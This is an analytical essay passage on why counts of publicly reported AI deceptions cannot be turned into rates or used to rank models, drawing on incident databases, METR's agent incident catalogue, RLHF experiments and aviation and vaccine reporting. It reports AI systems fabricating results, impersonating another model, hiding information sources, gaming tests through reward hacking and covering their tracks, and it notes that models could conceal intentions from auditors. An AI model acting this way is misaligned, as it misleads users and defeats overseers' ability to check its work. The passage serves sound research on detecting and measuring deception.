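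According to Mengesha and colleagues, the cases most likely to be recorded are acute, dramatic, novel and obviously caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to make themselves heard. A July 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, listed under *AI agent system users*, fits that description well. The AI investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory. He described an accident, not a deception. The entry has four reports attached, whereas a less prominent user who lost the same files might have had none.

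Harm that builds up slowly is under-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence rarely produce a distinct event to report. If a chatbot slightly distorted the truth every day for a year, it would be hard to write a news story about it, even if the user eventually found out.

### One laboratory study and its 32 news items

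In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, published research in which models behaved deceptively in controlled tests. The OECD runs a monitor that receives news articles already grouped by event and uses language models to classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Its entry for this research, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, classifies the event as a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't yet done so.

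The entry lists 36 news items. Four are Japanese articles about other subjects, such as a business partnership on AI risk management, and seem to have been grouped with the rest by mistake. The other 32 all cover the same study and appeared over six days in English, Spanish and Japanese. One TechCrunch article appears three times, once on TechCrunch and twice on other sites under the same headline, and WebProNews published three of the items.

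The headlines range from cautious to lurid. CNET asked whether AI is capable of "scheming", while Digit announced that "ChatGPT Lies and Schemes to Avoid Shut Down". The monitor also assesses each item automatically. It described the harms in a MediaNama article as "already demonstrated" and classified the article as an incident, but it classified most of the other articles on the same study as hazards or background information.

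A news search that week would have returned dozens of stories about AI systems lying, and no new case of a user being deceived. The OECD's monitor grouped the articles under one heading, but it doesn't always do so, because it processes articles in a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a follow-up article published outside the window may start a second entry for the same event.

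### The developer's decision to disclose

AI developers can see events that no user posts about, because they test their models before release and can monitor how their own staff use them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much a public list can depend on what developers choose to disclose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The catalogue contains 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Only some involved deception, which in 25 cases was combined with what METR calls overreach, where an agent knowingly goes beyond its task.

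Eighteen of the 44 cases came from METR's own evaluations. METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and picked the ones that seemed "most interesting" in a quick review. Another 21 came from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models: 13 from the Claude Mythos Preview card, seven from the Opus 4.7 card and one from the Opus 4.6 card. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies in the assessment supplied the last two anonymously.

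METR explains all this on the page, but the total is easier to repeat than the explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes the report as documenting 44 incidents, "including sandbox escapes, privilege escalation, fabrication of results" and attempts by agents to cover their tracks. That sentence includes the total and the most alarming categories but doesn't mention that METR chose many of the cases because they were interesting.

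The catalogue is even less suitable for comparing companies. Among the incidents from public documents, Anthropic has 21, OpenAI has three, and Google and Meta have none. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's and Meta's never misbehave. METR included every public incident that it found described in enough detail, so a company could stay off this part of the list by publishing nothing or by describing its incidents vaguely.

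In an invented example, one developer's agents deceive its staff 200 times in a year. The developer reads its logs carefully, finds half of the cases and publishes a fifth of those, or 20. A second developer's agents deceive its staff 1,000 times, but the company finds only a tenth of the cases and publishes a tenth of those, or 10. The first developer looks twice as bad, although its agents deceived staff only a fifth as often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents partly from company disclosures, lists as a limitation that its figures depend on how much a company invests in detection.

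A long list of disclosures isn't necessarily a sign of good behaviour. Anthropic's models may really have misbehaved more than others, and we can't tell from the catalogue whether they did. But if the public treats disclosure as a sign of guilt, companies will have a reason to disclose less, and they already say little. The AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one, according to Richards and colleagues.

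Companies may also be less likely to disclose the most serious cases. A company can publish a curious, harmless incident with little risk and may even gain a reputation for openness, but an incident that injured a customer could bring lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. So while striking cases are over-represented in what users and journalists make public, the worst cases inside companies could well be missing.

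### Severity and frequency

Someone might object that severe cases should get more attention. A covered-up deletion matters far more than a false claim about a test, so on this view deletions should dominate the public record.

Suppose each false claim in the worked example costs the user $20 in wasted time, and the destructive act costs $100,000. The 1,000 false claims then cost $20,000 in total, and the single destructive act accounts for about 83% of the harm, the same as its share of the posts. With these costs, the posts would accurately reflect where the harm lies, and a developer would be right to fix the deletion problem first.

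But the posts would still be wrong about frequency by a factor of 5,000. A reader who judges frequency from them and then gives destructive acts extra weight because they are worse counts severity twice. In the example, this reader would conclude that destructive acts cause 25,000 times as much harm as false claims, when the true figure is five times. Severity is a reason to respond to a case first, but it doesn't show how many similar cases there are.

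Public attention doesn't track severity very closely. Gemini's jealous remarks were striking, but nothing in the Common Dreams account suggests that they harmed the user. A false report that a safety check had passed could do serious damage but would make a dull post. A team deciding how to use a coding agent needs backups because deletions are damaging, and it needs to check the agent's test results because false claims are common. Public reports would probably prompt the team to keep backups but not to check test results.

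## Lies that users cannot notice

Users can post only about deceptions they have noticed, and what they notice may be as unrepresentative as what they post. The argument assumes that users notice a lie mainly when they can check the claim, that they consult AI systems largely about things they can't easily check, and that fewer people notice better lies. If so, public reports over-sample crude lies about checkable matters, and would do so even if users posted every lie they caught.

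Much of the evidence concerns false statements in general, not lies specifically. This often makes little difference for detection, since a user who opens an empty folder learns that the system's claim to have saved files there was false, whether it lied or made a mistake. But honest mistakes can occur anywhere, while a system that aims to be believed, or that training has shaped to be believed, may make its false statements where people don't look.

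### Claims that look the same whether true or false

A buyer can judge a shirt before paying for it and a tin of tuna after eating it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind of good, now known as a *credence good*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The operation is worth having if the organ is diseased, but the patient's experience afterwards is the same whether it was or not. Credence goods are open to fraud because the expert who tells the customer what they need is often the one who sells it. A coding agent is in a similar position when it both runs the tests and reports whether they passed.

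AI systems' claims can be sorted the same way. A user can check at once whether a file exists or a program runs. Users discover that other claims are false only later, through their consequences, such as a claim that a visa form is the right one or that a shrub will survive the winter. Users never discover that some claims are false, because their experience is the same either way. If a chatbot says it compared forty hotels before recommending three, and the user has a pleasant stay at one of them, nothing about the stay will reveal that it compared only five.

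As in the hotel example, users often cannot check a system's claims about how it reached its answer, even when the answer itself is easy to check. A user can confirm that a total is correct without learning whether the system looked up the figures, calculated them or guessed.

Whether users can check a claim also depends on what they know and how much effort they will make. An accountant may spot a false statement about tax that a client would never question. Users could check almost any claim by hiring an expert or getting the system's logs, but few will do that for a hotel recommendation.

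### Three deceptions that ended in an admission

Three of the posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X show how long a false claim can go unnoticed when checking it takes effort. In one, an AI system gave a user win rates, profit figures and specific dates from a supposed backtest, a trial of a trading strategy on past market data. It later admitted that it had never run a backtest on the user's data and had invented the numbers "to sound authoritative".

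A user who can program could have exposed this at once by running the backtest, but one who simply started trading would have had only the profits or losses to go on. Strategies with excellent, genuine backtests often lose money, so a loss wouldn't show that the backtest was invented. If the strategy made a profit, the user would have had no reason to check.

In another post, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start a copy of Claude Opus. The agent failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours, inventing capabilities and stories. The user presumably wanted Opus because they expected better work from it. But they would have needed a good idea of what Opus would have produced to notice the substitution from the work alone. Technical records of which model was running would have revealed the substitution much faster.

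In the longest of the three cases, Grok invented review queues and ticket numbers for a user who was submitting edits to Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia run by Grok's maker, xAI. For months, it also described ways to escalate a request to human staff and a process for publishing the edits, though it had access to neither. It gave waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, so the user could have found a problem within days, but missed customer service deadlines have many innocent explanations.

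All three systems eventually admitted what they had done, two of them after long periods in which the user apparently hadn't found out the truth independently. A system that kept lying might never have appeared in the collection. Chatbots also confess to things they didn't do, so the posts may over-represent systems that readily admit fault, including some that had only made mistakes.

Another post depended on the user seeing text that a system could easily have hidden. Google's Gemini mentioned that the user had worked with Alembic, a database tool. When the user asked how it knew, Gemini replied that it had made a logical inference, but its visible reasoning referred to stored information about the user and a plan to conceal the source. (Such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn.) Without seeing that reasoning, the user would have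 had only Gemini's plausible explanation.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for posts showing unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer. Researchers have documented this in experiments, but the team found no clear case in its collection. The team suggests that unfaithful reasoning may be too subtle for people to notice outside an experiment, although the search terms or the scoring could also have missed such posts.

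### Human lie detection without evidence

The claim that users catch lies mainly by checking would be wrong if people could often recognise a lie from the way someone tells it. Psychologists have tested this many times with human liars. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50%. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

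The judges caught 47% of the lies, but they also wrongly called 39% of the true statements lies. Suppose that a chatbot makes 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, and a user judges them with the same accuracy. The user would catch 47 lies but also wrongly call about 3,860 true statements lies, so only about 1.2% of the accusations would be correct. Ordinary users are much less suspicious because they haven't been told to look for lies, but they also catch fewer lies as a result.

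Bond and DePaulo consider people somewhat able to separate lies from truths. Relative to how much judges differ from one another, the average ability is about as large as a typical effect in social psychology. However, the judges could often see or hear the speaker, while a user reading a chatbot's reply has only the text. People may also look for the wrong signs in that text. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a later set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). If users judge AI systems the same way, they will tend not to suspect a fluent and well-organised answer, even when it's false.

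There is good reason not to apply the 54% figure directly to everyday life, because the judges generally met a stranger briefly and had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which judges already knew the person they were judging, and studies that gave judges training or systematic aids. According to the British Psychological Society, the deception researcher Timothy Levine and his team object that a real interrogator can question a suspect strategically to draw out the truth. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) also summarises Levine's case for gathering information rather than passively watching someone.

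This objection supports the premise, since the remedy Levine proposes is a form of checking. It also suggests that users could do better by asking for evidence they can check, such as a test log or the exact location of a file. Asking an agent "Are you sure?" mostly produces more claims from the agent, as the user with the unsaved files discovered. Asking for evidence can still fail if the agent invents it. In one of the X posts, a coding agent that had repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard also made up data to make the fix appear to work.

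Bond and DePaulo also mention the psychologist Paul Ekman's point that people get too little feedback on their mistakes to get better at detecting lies. Someone who never finds out that a statement was a lie can't learn what they missed. If nothing ever exposes a system's lies, a user could rely on it for years and become more confident in it with each one.

### Whether people ask mostly about what they cannot check

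Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people who ask an AI system a question because they don't know the answer may still be able to check the reply. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue will usually recognise the solution, and someone who can't write a program can still see that it crashes. Users can judge the results of many other requests, such as a shortened email, by reading them. The premise is therefore too broad if it means that users can't check most of what they ask for.

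A narrower, more defensible claim is that people ask AI systems many questions whose answers they can't easily check, including some that matter a great deal to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for cases in which an interaction might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems of all three kinds were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, and healthcare and wellness.

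In some of the troubling conversations, Claude made claims that users would have found very hard to test. It told some users that someone in their lives was "toxic" or "narcissistic", and it assured others that their elaborate beliefs about being persecuted were correct. The person accused of narcissism wasn't there to give another account, and a user who believes in a conspiracy can interpret almost anything as confirmation.

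The study rated each conversation's potential to mislead someone. It did not establish what caused Claude's replies, so these results do not measure deception. A model that simply agrees too readily could have produced many of the replies. Whatever the cause, the user has received an assurance about something important and has no practical way to test it.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. A company that relied on ratings to find these cases would therefore have seen users who seemed satisfied.

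Users may have given high ratings for reasons other than failing to notice a problem. Some may have understood what they were getting and liked it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else's judgement. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and a rating given straight after a reply can't reflect consequences that appear a month later. The ratings do show that a user's approval is no sign that their beliefs are accurate.

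Users may not check an answer even when they can. In some of the conversations about romantic messages, users accepted Claude's drafts word for word or with few changes and came back for the next one. Sharma and colleagues were looking for this sort of reliance, so the examples don't show how common it is among users. They do show that people sometimes skip even the easy check of whether a message sounds like them.

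### How training can make false answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether ordinary training can make a model's false statements harder to notice without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers usually train a second model to predict the human ratings, then adjust the first model to score well on those predictions.

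In the question-answering part of the experiment, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, recruited on a freelancing website, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision. Wen and colleagues already knew the right answers because other people had worked them out without a time limit.

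RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward based on general user preferences, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models learned to select evidence that suited their answer, invent evidence, and make consistent but untrue arguments.

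A programming version gave a similar result. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. After RLHF, the share of wrong programs that they approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model produced flawed programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. It also made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and its code was harder to read.

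These results fit the definition of deception fairly well, especially for question answering. Training rewarded answers predicted to convince people, so the habits that misled the evaluators survived partly because they were convincing. The results don't show that the models internally represented their answers as false, so the models may not have been lying.

The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and companies now train much larger models in more varied ways. The evaluators also had limited time. A reader with more time would surely have caught more of the errors, although many real users spend less than three minutes on an answer.

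Later evidence suggests that the underlying problem persists. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts ratings during training. Although this model had been explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices higher. They also note that human feedback is still central to training, though companies now supplement it with other material, such as examples generated from written principles.

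An experiment on Reddit shows how easily a false identity can go unnoticed. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts claimed to belong to a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The experiment is evidence about detection, not about how often AI systems deceive people on their own, because the researchers set up the deception and ran the accounts. Readers had little to go on, since a life story is nearly impossible to check on an anonymous forum.

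Advanced models don't always deceive skilfully. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* presents it as somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated "brazenly" in testing. That's a fair point about the cheating that testers found, but it's weaker evidence about the model's cheating in general, because testers would find the brazen cases first.

### Calculator hacking

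Even a simple false impression can escape notice, as a behaviour called *calculator hacking* shows. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, could search the web with a browser tool. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the model sometimes used this tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

Suppose a user asks what a 15% tip on a $64 bill would be, and the model types the sum into the browser tool, then replies as though it had looked up the answer. The answer, $9.60, is correct, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal anything wrong, and the user won't be harmed. The model misrepresented how it got the answer, and the user would have to inspect the tool's activity to discover this. The pretence could matter much more if the user wanted current information, because they might trust a figure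 they believe came from a source the model never consulted.

Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Whether it also counts as deception depends on whether training rewarded it because graders believed the model had searched or simply because the model had used the browser.

OpenAI's researchers showed that an automated audit could find calculator hacking without relying on complaints. They had GPT-5.1 write the next reply in conversations with a previous model, then ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that this process would have revealed the behaviour before release. However, the test was retrospective, since the researchers already knew about the behaviour.

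Calculator hacking supports the claim that a behaviour can be simple and common enough to measure, yet give most users little chance of noticing it. It would be wrong to cite it as a deception that no user noticed, because Williams and colleagues don't report whether anyone complained, and a user who opened the record of the model's tool use might well have found it odd.

Williams and colleagues track other behaviours that are similarly hard for users to see, such as a model presenting information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Their automated graders can look for this because they can read the model's full reasoning, which the public can't.

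### How the commoner kind of lie can almost disappear

If users notice one kind of lie more often than another, the less common kind can appear more common. Suppose an AI system tells 100 crude lies, such as claiming to have created a file that doesn't exist, and users notice 20% of them. It also tells 200 subtle lies, such as claiming to have read a report that it only skimmed, and users notice 2% of those. Users then notice 20 crude lies and 4 subtle ones.

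Crude lies are then a third of all lies but five-sixths of the detected ones. Even if users post about every lie they notice, readers will see five crude lies for every subtle one, although subtle lies are twice as common. With these totals, crude lies will outnumber subtle ones in the posts whenever they are more than twice as likely to be noticed. The detection rates are invented, but a difference of more than twofold seems plausible when a crude lie leaves an empty folder behind and a subtle one leaves no trace.

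Uneven detection can also distort trends. Suppose that, a year later, developers have halved the number of crude lies to 50, while the number of subtle lies has doubled to 400. Users now detect 10 crude lies and 8 subtle ones. The total number of lies has risen from 300 to 450, but the number detected has fallen from 24 to 18. A developer that judged its progress by complaints would conclude that its product had become more honest.

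Wen and colleagues' results show that something like this can happen. Of every 1,000 wrong answers in their first comparison, evaluators did not approve 590 before training and 349 afterwards. If each unapproved answer had led to a complaint, complaints would have fallen by about 41% with no reduction in the number of wrong answers.

If users learn to ask for logs, or if software starts to show automatically which commands an agent ran, users will detect a larger share of lies. Complaints could then increase even if the number of lies stays the same or falls.

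### Whether consequences eventually expose lies

One objection is that a lie's consequences eventually expose it. The user needs a file and finds it missing, bad medical advice leads to illness, or a lawyer is embarrassed when a judge looks up an invented citation. On this view, most undetected lies either haven't been detected yet or are too trivial to matter.

This is true of some lies, and high stakes help because they give other people a reason to check. Sharma and colleagues also found users who later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. One remarked "it wasn't me", and another thought they should have trusted their own intuition. These users realised that something had gone wrong without anyone auditing their conversations.

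But a consequence exposes a lie only if the person can trace it back to the lie. The trader with the invented backtest may blame the market. A patient who recovers slowly after following a chatbot's false assurance may never know that another treatment would have worked faster. The lie in the appendix example is even harder to detect, because the consequences are the same whether or not the expert told the truth. A lie can matter even when the individual notices no consequence, since a patient who has an unnecessary operation still pays for it and takes the risk.

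Delay also causes problems for anyone counting reports. The user who waited months for Grok's review queue eventually learned the truth, but a count made in the meantime would have missed the case. If a lie takes a year to come out, the system that told it may no longer be on sale, and the user may not remember which chatbot gave the advice.

Checking many cases together can expose lies that individual users have no way of noticing. No single patient can tell that their appendix was healthy, but a hospital that examines every appendix after removal can find a surgeon who takes out too many healthy ones. Similarly, a company could compare thousands of agents' claims to have run tests with the records of the commands they executed, but someone has to decide to make that comparison.

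### Whether anyone can test the claim

The other objection is that no evidence could disprove a claim about undetected lies, since finding lies would show that AI systems lie and finding none would show that they lie well. Transformer describes a similar worry about safety testing, where it is becoming hard to tell whether testers found no serious misalignment because there is none or because the model is an excellent liar.

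The argument about reports depends only on the claim that users miss many lies that someone with more time, skill or access could find. The objection works against the stronger claim that AI systems tell lies no method could ever detect. The weaker claim can be tested, and Wen and colleagues tested a version of it for false answers. They gave people statements that the researchers already knew to be true or false and counted how many false ones people accepted as true.

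Outside the laboratory, log-based measurement can test the claim. Suppose that researchers draw 10,000 conversations with a coding agent and compare its claims with the command records. They find 40 deceptive claims of finished work and contact the users, who had noticed 6 of them. The estimated detection probability is 15%. If the users had noticed 38, the idea that most such deceptions go undetected would be wrong, at least for this agent and this kind of claim. (Contacting the users matters because a person may find the problem later and never mention it in the conversation.)

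Finding no lies in the sample would also be informative. If the researchers' method catches 80% of lies of a certain type and finds none in 10,000 conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such lies is below roughly 4 in 10,000. This bound depends on the 80% catch rate, which they could estimate by planting known lies in the sample and counting how many the method catches.

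However, planted lies can be misleadingly easy to find. Wen and colleagues tested a detection technique that examines a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% (where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but did no better than chance on models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

Williams and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they audited about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. In their statistical argument, they assumed that the audit would recognise any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Their main evidence for this assumption was the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking. They describe this evidence as limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

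Auditors can miss rare lies because their sample is too small. A deception that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Auditors can miss other lies because they rely on the model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions, in which case auditors would find less deception even if the models deceived just as often.

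## Why a count of reports cannot be converted into a rate

Someone who has counted reports of AI deception will naturally want to know how often the deception itself happens. The count does depend on the rate, but it depends on several other things too:

R = N × p × d × s × c + F

- R is the expected number of reports in a collection.
- N is the denominator, the number of interactions in which deception could have occurred.
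- p is the rate, the share of those interactions in which it did occur.
- d is the detection probability, the chance that the person deceived notices.
- s is the reporting probability, the chance that a noticed event becomes public.
- c is the chance that whoever compiles the collection finds the report and accepts it.
- F is the number of false reports in the collection.

The probabilities multiply because each one applies only to the cases that survived the step before. Suppose a million interactions with an AI system include 1,000 events. If users notice 20% of them, that leaves 200. If they post about 1% of those, there are two posts, and a researcher who finds half of all posts will on average find one. If the researcher also accepts three false reports, the collection has four entries, and three of them are wrong. (The formula assumes that the researcher merges duplicate reports of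 the same event.)

### One count and many possible rates

Suppose a collection contains 700 reports, about as many as the study of posts on X. Suppose also that all of them are genuine and that they come from 10 billion interactions, an invented figure. Then p × d × s × c must equal 7 in 100 million, but many combinations of the four terms give that product.

Very different rates of deception could produce the same count, such as seven reports per 100 million interactions. Perhaps users notice one deceptive event in ten and post about one in a thousand of those, and the researcher finds 7% of the posts. Then seven events in a million reach the collection, and the AI systems deceived someone in 1 interaction in 100. Or perhaps users notice half of all events and post about 28% of those, and the researcher finds half of the posts. Then 7% of events reach the collection, and the rate is 1 in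 a million.

The collection would contain 700 reports at either rate, even though the higher rate is 10,000 times the lower. A person who uses an AI system ten times a day would encounter a deception about every ten days at the higher rate, and less than once every 270 years at the lower.

Judgement can rule out some rates. The second combination, for example, seems unrealistic, since hardly anyone posts about 28% of what annoys them. If at most one event in 400 reaches the collection, the rate must be at least about 1 in 36,000. But this minimum depends on the guess of one in 400 as much as on the count. If as many as one in 40 could reach it, the minimum drops to 1 in 360,000.

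The number of false reports is also unknown. If 630 of the 700 reports are false, every rate above is ten times too high. The number of false reports also tends to grow with use, because more use means more ordinary errors for people to mistake for lies. Suppose the systems never deceive anyone but make an honest false claim in 1 interaction in 1,000, and one in 20,000 of these claims ends up in the collection as a lie. Over 10 billion interactions, that produces 500 false reports.

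A margin of error around the count would cover only chance variation in the number of reports. For 700 independent reports, it would be about 50 either way. That margin leaves out the uncertainty about the other terms, which is far larger.

### Why counts cannot rank models either

Counts would show which of two models deceives people more often if everything except p were about the same for both, but d and s depend on what people use a model for and who those people are. In this invented example, Model A is a coding agent that sometimes claims to have saved files that don't exist. Model B answers general questions and sometimes claims to have consulted sources it never opened.

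| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions (N) | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Rate (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Events (N × p) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Detection probability (d) | 50% | 1% |
| Reporting probability (s) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of collection (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected reports, with none false | 25 | 1 |

Model B deceives people ten times as often as Model A, yet Model A gets 25 times as many reports. Dividing the report counts by the number of interactions doesn't correct this, because both models have the same number of interactions.

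A real model would produce several kinds of deception, so its detection probability is an average over all of them. That average changes whenever the mix changes, even if users are as careful as before.

A very large gap in reports per interaction is stronger evidence that one model deceives more often than another. If one model draws 1,000 times as many reports per interaction, the remaining terms would have to differ by a factor of more than 1,000 to reverse the order. Smaller gaps could be more informative if a company randomly assigned its users to two versions of a model over the same weeks, since the two groups would then have similar habits and tasks. But if one version deceived people more convincingly, fewer of its users would notice, and it could still attract fewer complaints.

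### Warnings from aviation and medicine

Older voluntary reporting systems have the same problem. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can send confidential accounts of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was set up in 1976 and is run by NASA. NASA's *ASRS Database Report Set Altitude Deviations* (2008) opens with a warning that the presence of reports on a topic cannot "be used to infer the prevalence of that problem".

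NASA was receiving several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but it didn't know whether these made up more than half of all such deviations or only a small fraction. The same document warns that near-collisions may appear more common in one area than another simply because pilots in the first area are more supportive of the reporting system. Comparing Models A and B presents the same problem, since one model's users may be more willing to file reports than the other's.

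Incentives affect the aviation count too. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days. The FAA acknowledges that some people may therefore report to reduce their own culpability. A pilot who flew too high has this extra reason to file, unlike one who only noticed a confusing runway sign.

ASRS also provides a real value for something like c. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports go into the database. The number of database entries therefore understates the number of reports by a factor of more than five, and neither number includes the incidents that nobody reported.

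Changes in N can greatly change the count. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. This 39% drop most likely happened because the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. By 2023 the total had recovered to 106,087. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed the increase as a sign that aviation workers were engaged with safety. NASA may be right, but more flights or more dangerous flights would also have raised the total.

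The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two US health agencies, accepts reports from anyone about health problems after vaccination. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that the number of reports alone is not evidence about the "existence, severity, frequency, or rates of problems" associated with vaccines. Drug regulators have similar systems, including FAERS in the United States and the Yellow Card scheme in the United Kingdom, and their report counts have the same weakness.

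VAERS receives reports of only a small fraction of the health problems that follow vaccination, and the fraction varies widely depending on the problem. Injections often cause a sore arm, which few people bother to report. But researchers have estimated that VAERS received reports of 68% of the cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, and 47% of the cases of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, after rotavirus vaccination. Someone who used the polio figure to estimate how often vaccines cause sore arms would wrongly conclude that they hardly ever do.

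Many VAERS reports describe coincidences. Infants in the United States get most of their early vaccines between two and six months of age, when the risk of sudden infant death syndrome is also highest, so some will die shortly after a vaccination that didn't cause the death. To judge whether a problem is unusually common after vaccination, researchers need to know how common it is otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* notes that the public database doesn't contain this background rate. For AI deception, the equivalent is the rate at which a system makes honest errors that look like lies, and a collection of screenshots doesn't contain that either.

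Even a decision about what to publish can change the number of reports. Until May 2025, the public VAERS data included only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. The agencies then added the follow-up reports, so the data grew although nobody had reported a new health problem.

Publicity can raise a count in several ways at once, even if AI systems deceive people no more often than before. After a famous case, people who notice something similar are more likely to post about it, which raises s. They may also reinterpret an ordinary error as a lie, or go looking for bad behaviour, which raises F. Journalists and researchers may search harder, which raises c. If the collector doesn't merge duplicates, retellings inflate the count further, like the 112 posts on X about one agent that deleted a user's emails.

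Aviation and vaccine reports also have safeguards that posts about AI lack. Aviation reports usually come from trained professionals, and an analyst may phone them to clarify details. VAERS requests medical records for serious cases, and knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. Even with these safeguards, the people who run these systems won't calculate a rate from their reports, so it's hard to see how anyone could calculate one from screenshots.

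### Whether the true number must be higher than the count

A common fallback is to treat the count as a minimum. If a researcher has found 700 reports and most deceptions go unreported, the argument goes, there must have been more than 700 deceptions. NASA reasons the same way about its own data. If ASRS received 881 reports of aircraft straying from their course in a year, then "it can be known with some certainty" that at least 881 such events occurred.

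However, NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports, so the count may include false ones. The argument therefore assumes that the events missing from the collection outnumber the false reports. Otherwise, with duplicates again merged, the number of events would not be higher than the count.

Suppose 600 of the 700 reports are false and 100 are genuine. If the collection missed 10,000 events, the true number is 10,100, and the fallback argument's conclusion is correct. If it missed only 300, the true number is 400, and the count of 700 is too high. If all 700 reports are false and the collection missed nothing, there were no events.

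NASA's assumption seems reasonable in aviation. A pilot can generally tell from the instruments and the flight plan whether the aircraft went off course, and has little reason to report a mistake they didn't make. But whether an AI system deceived someone depends on why it produced a false impression, which the user usually can't see. It is therefore much more plausible that a large share of AI deception reports are false.

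Even so, the conclusion is probably true of AI deception in the broad sense, because users have a huge number of interactions, they can't check many of the claims they receive, and few of them post about what they notice. It's less certain for lies in the narrow sense. Someone who thinks AI systems almost never state what they represent as false could accept every transcript in a collection as authentic and still say the collection overstates the number of lies.

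Verifying reports gives a firmer minimum count. If a researcher can show that 100 of the 700 cases involved deception, then at least 100 events occurred, however many of the other 600 were mistakes. Turning that count into a minimum rate still requires N, the total number of interactions. The minimum rate would be 1 in 100 million if there were 10 billion interactions, but 1 in 100 if there were 10,000. Without N, the 100 verified cases show only that the rate is above zero.

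Minimum counts can't be used to rank models either. If verified reports establish at least 100 events for one developer's model and at least ten for another's, the second model could still have had more.

### Dividing by the number of users

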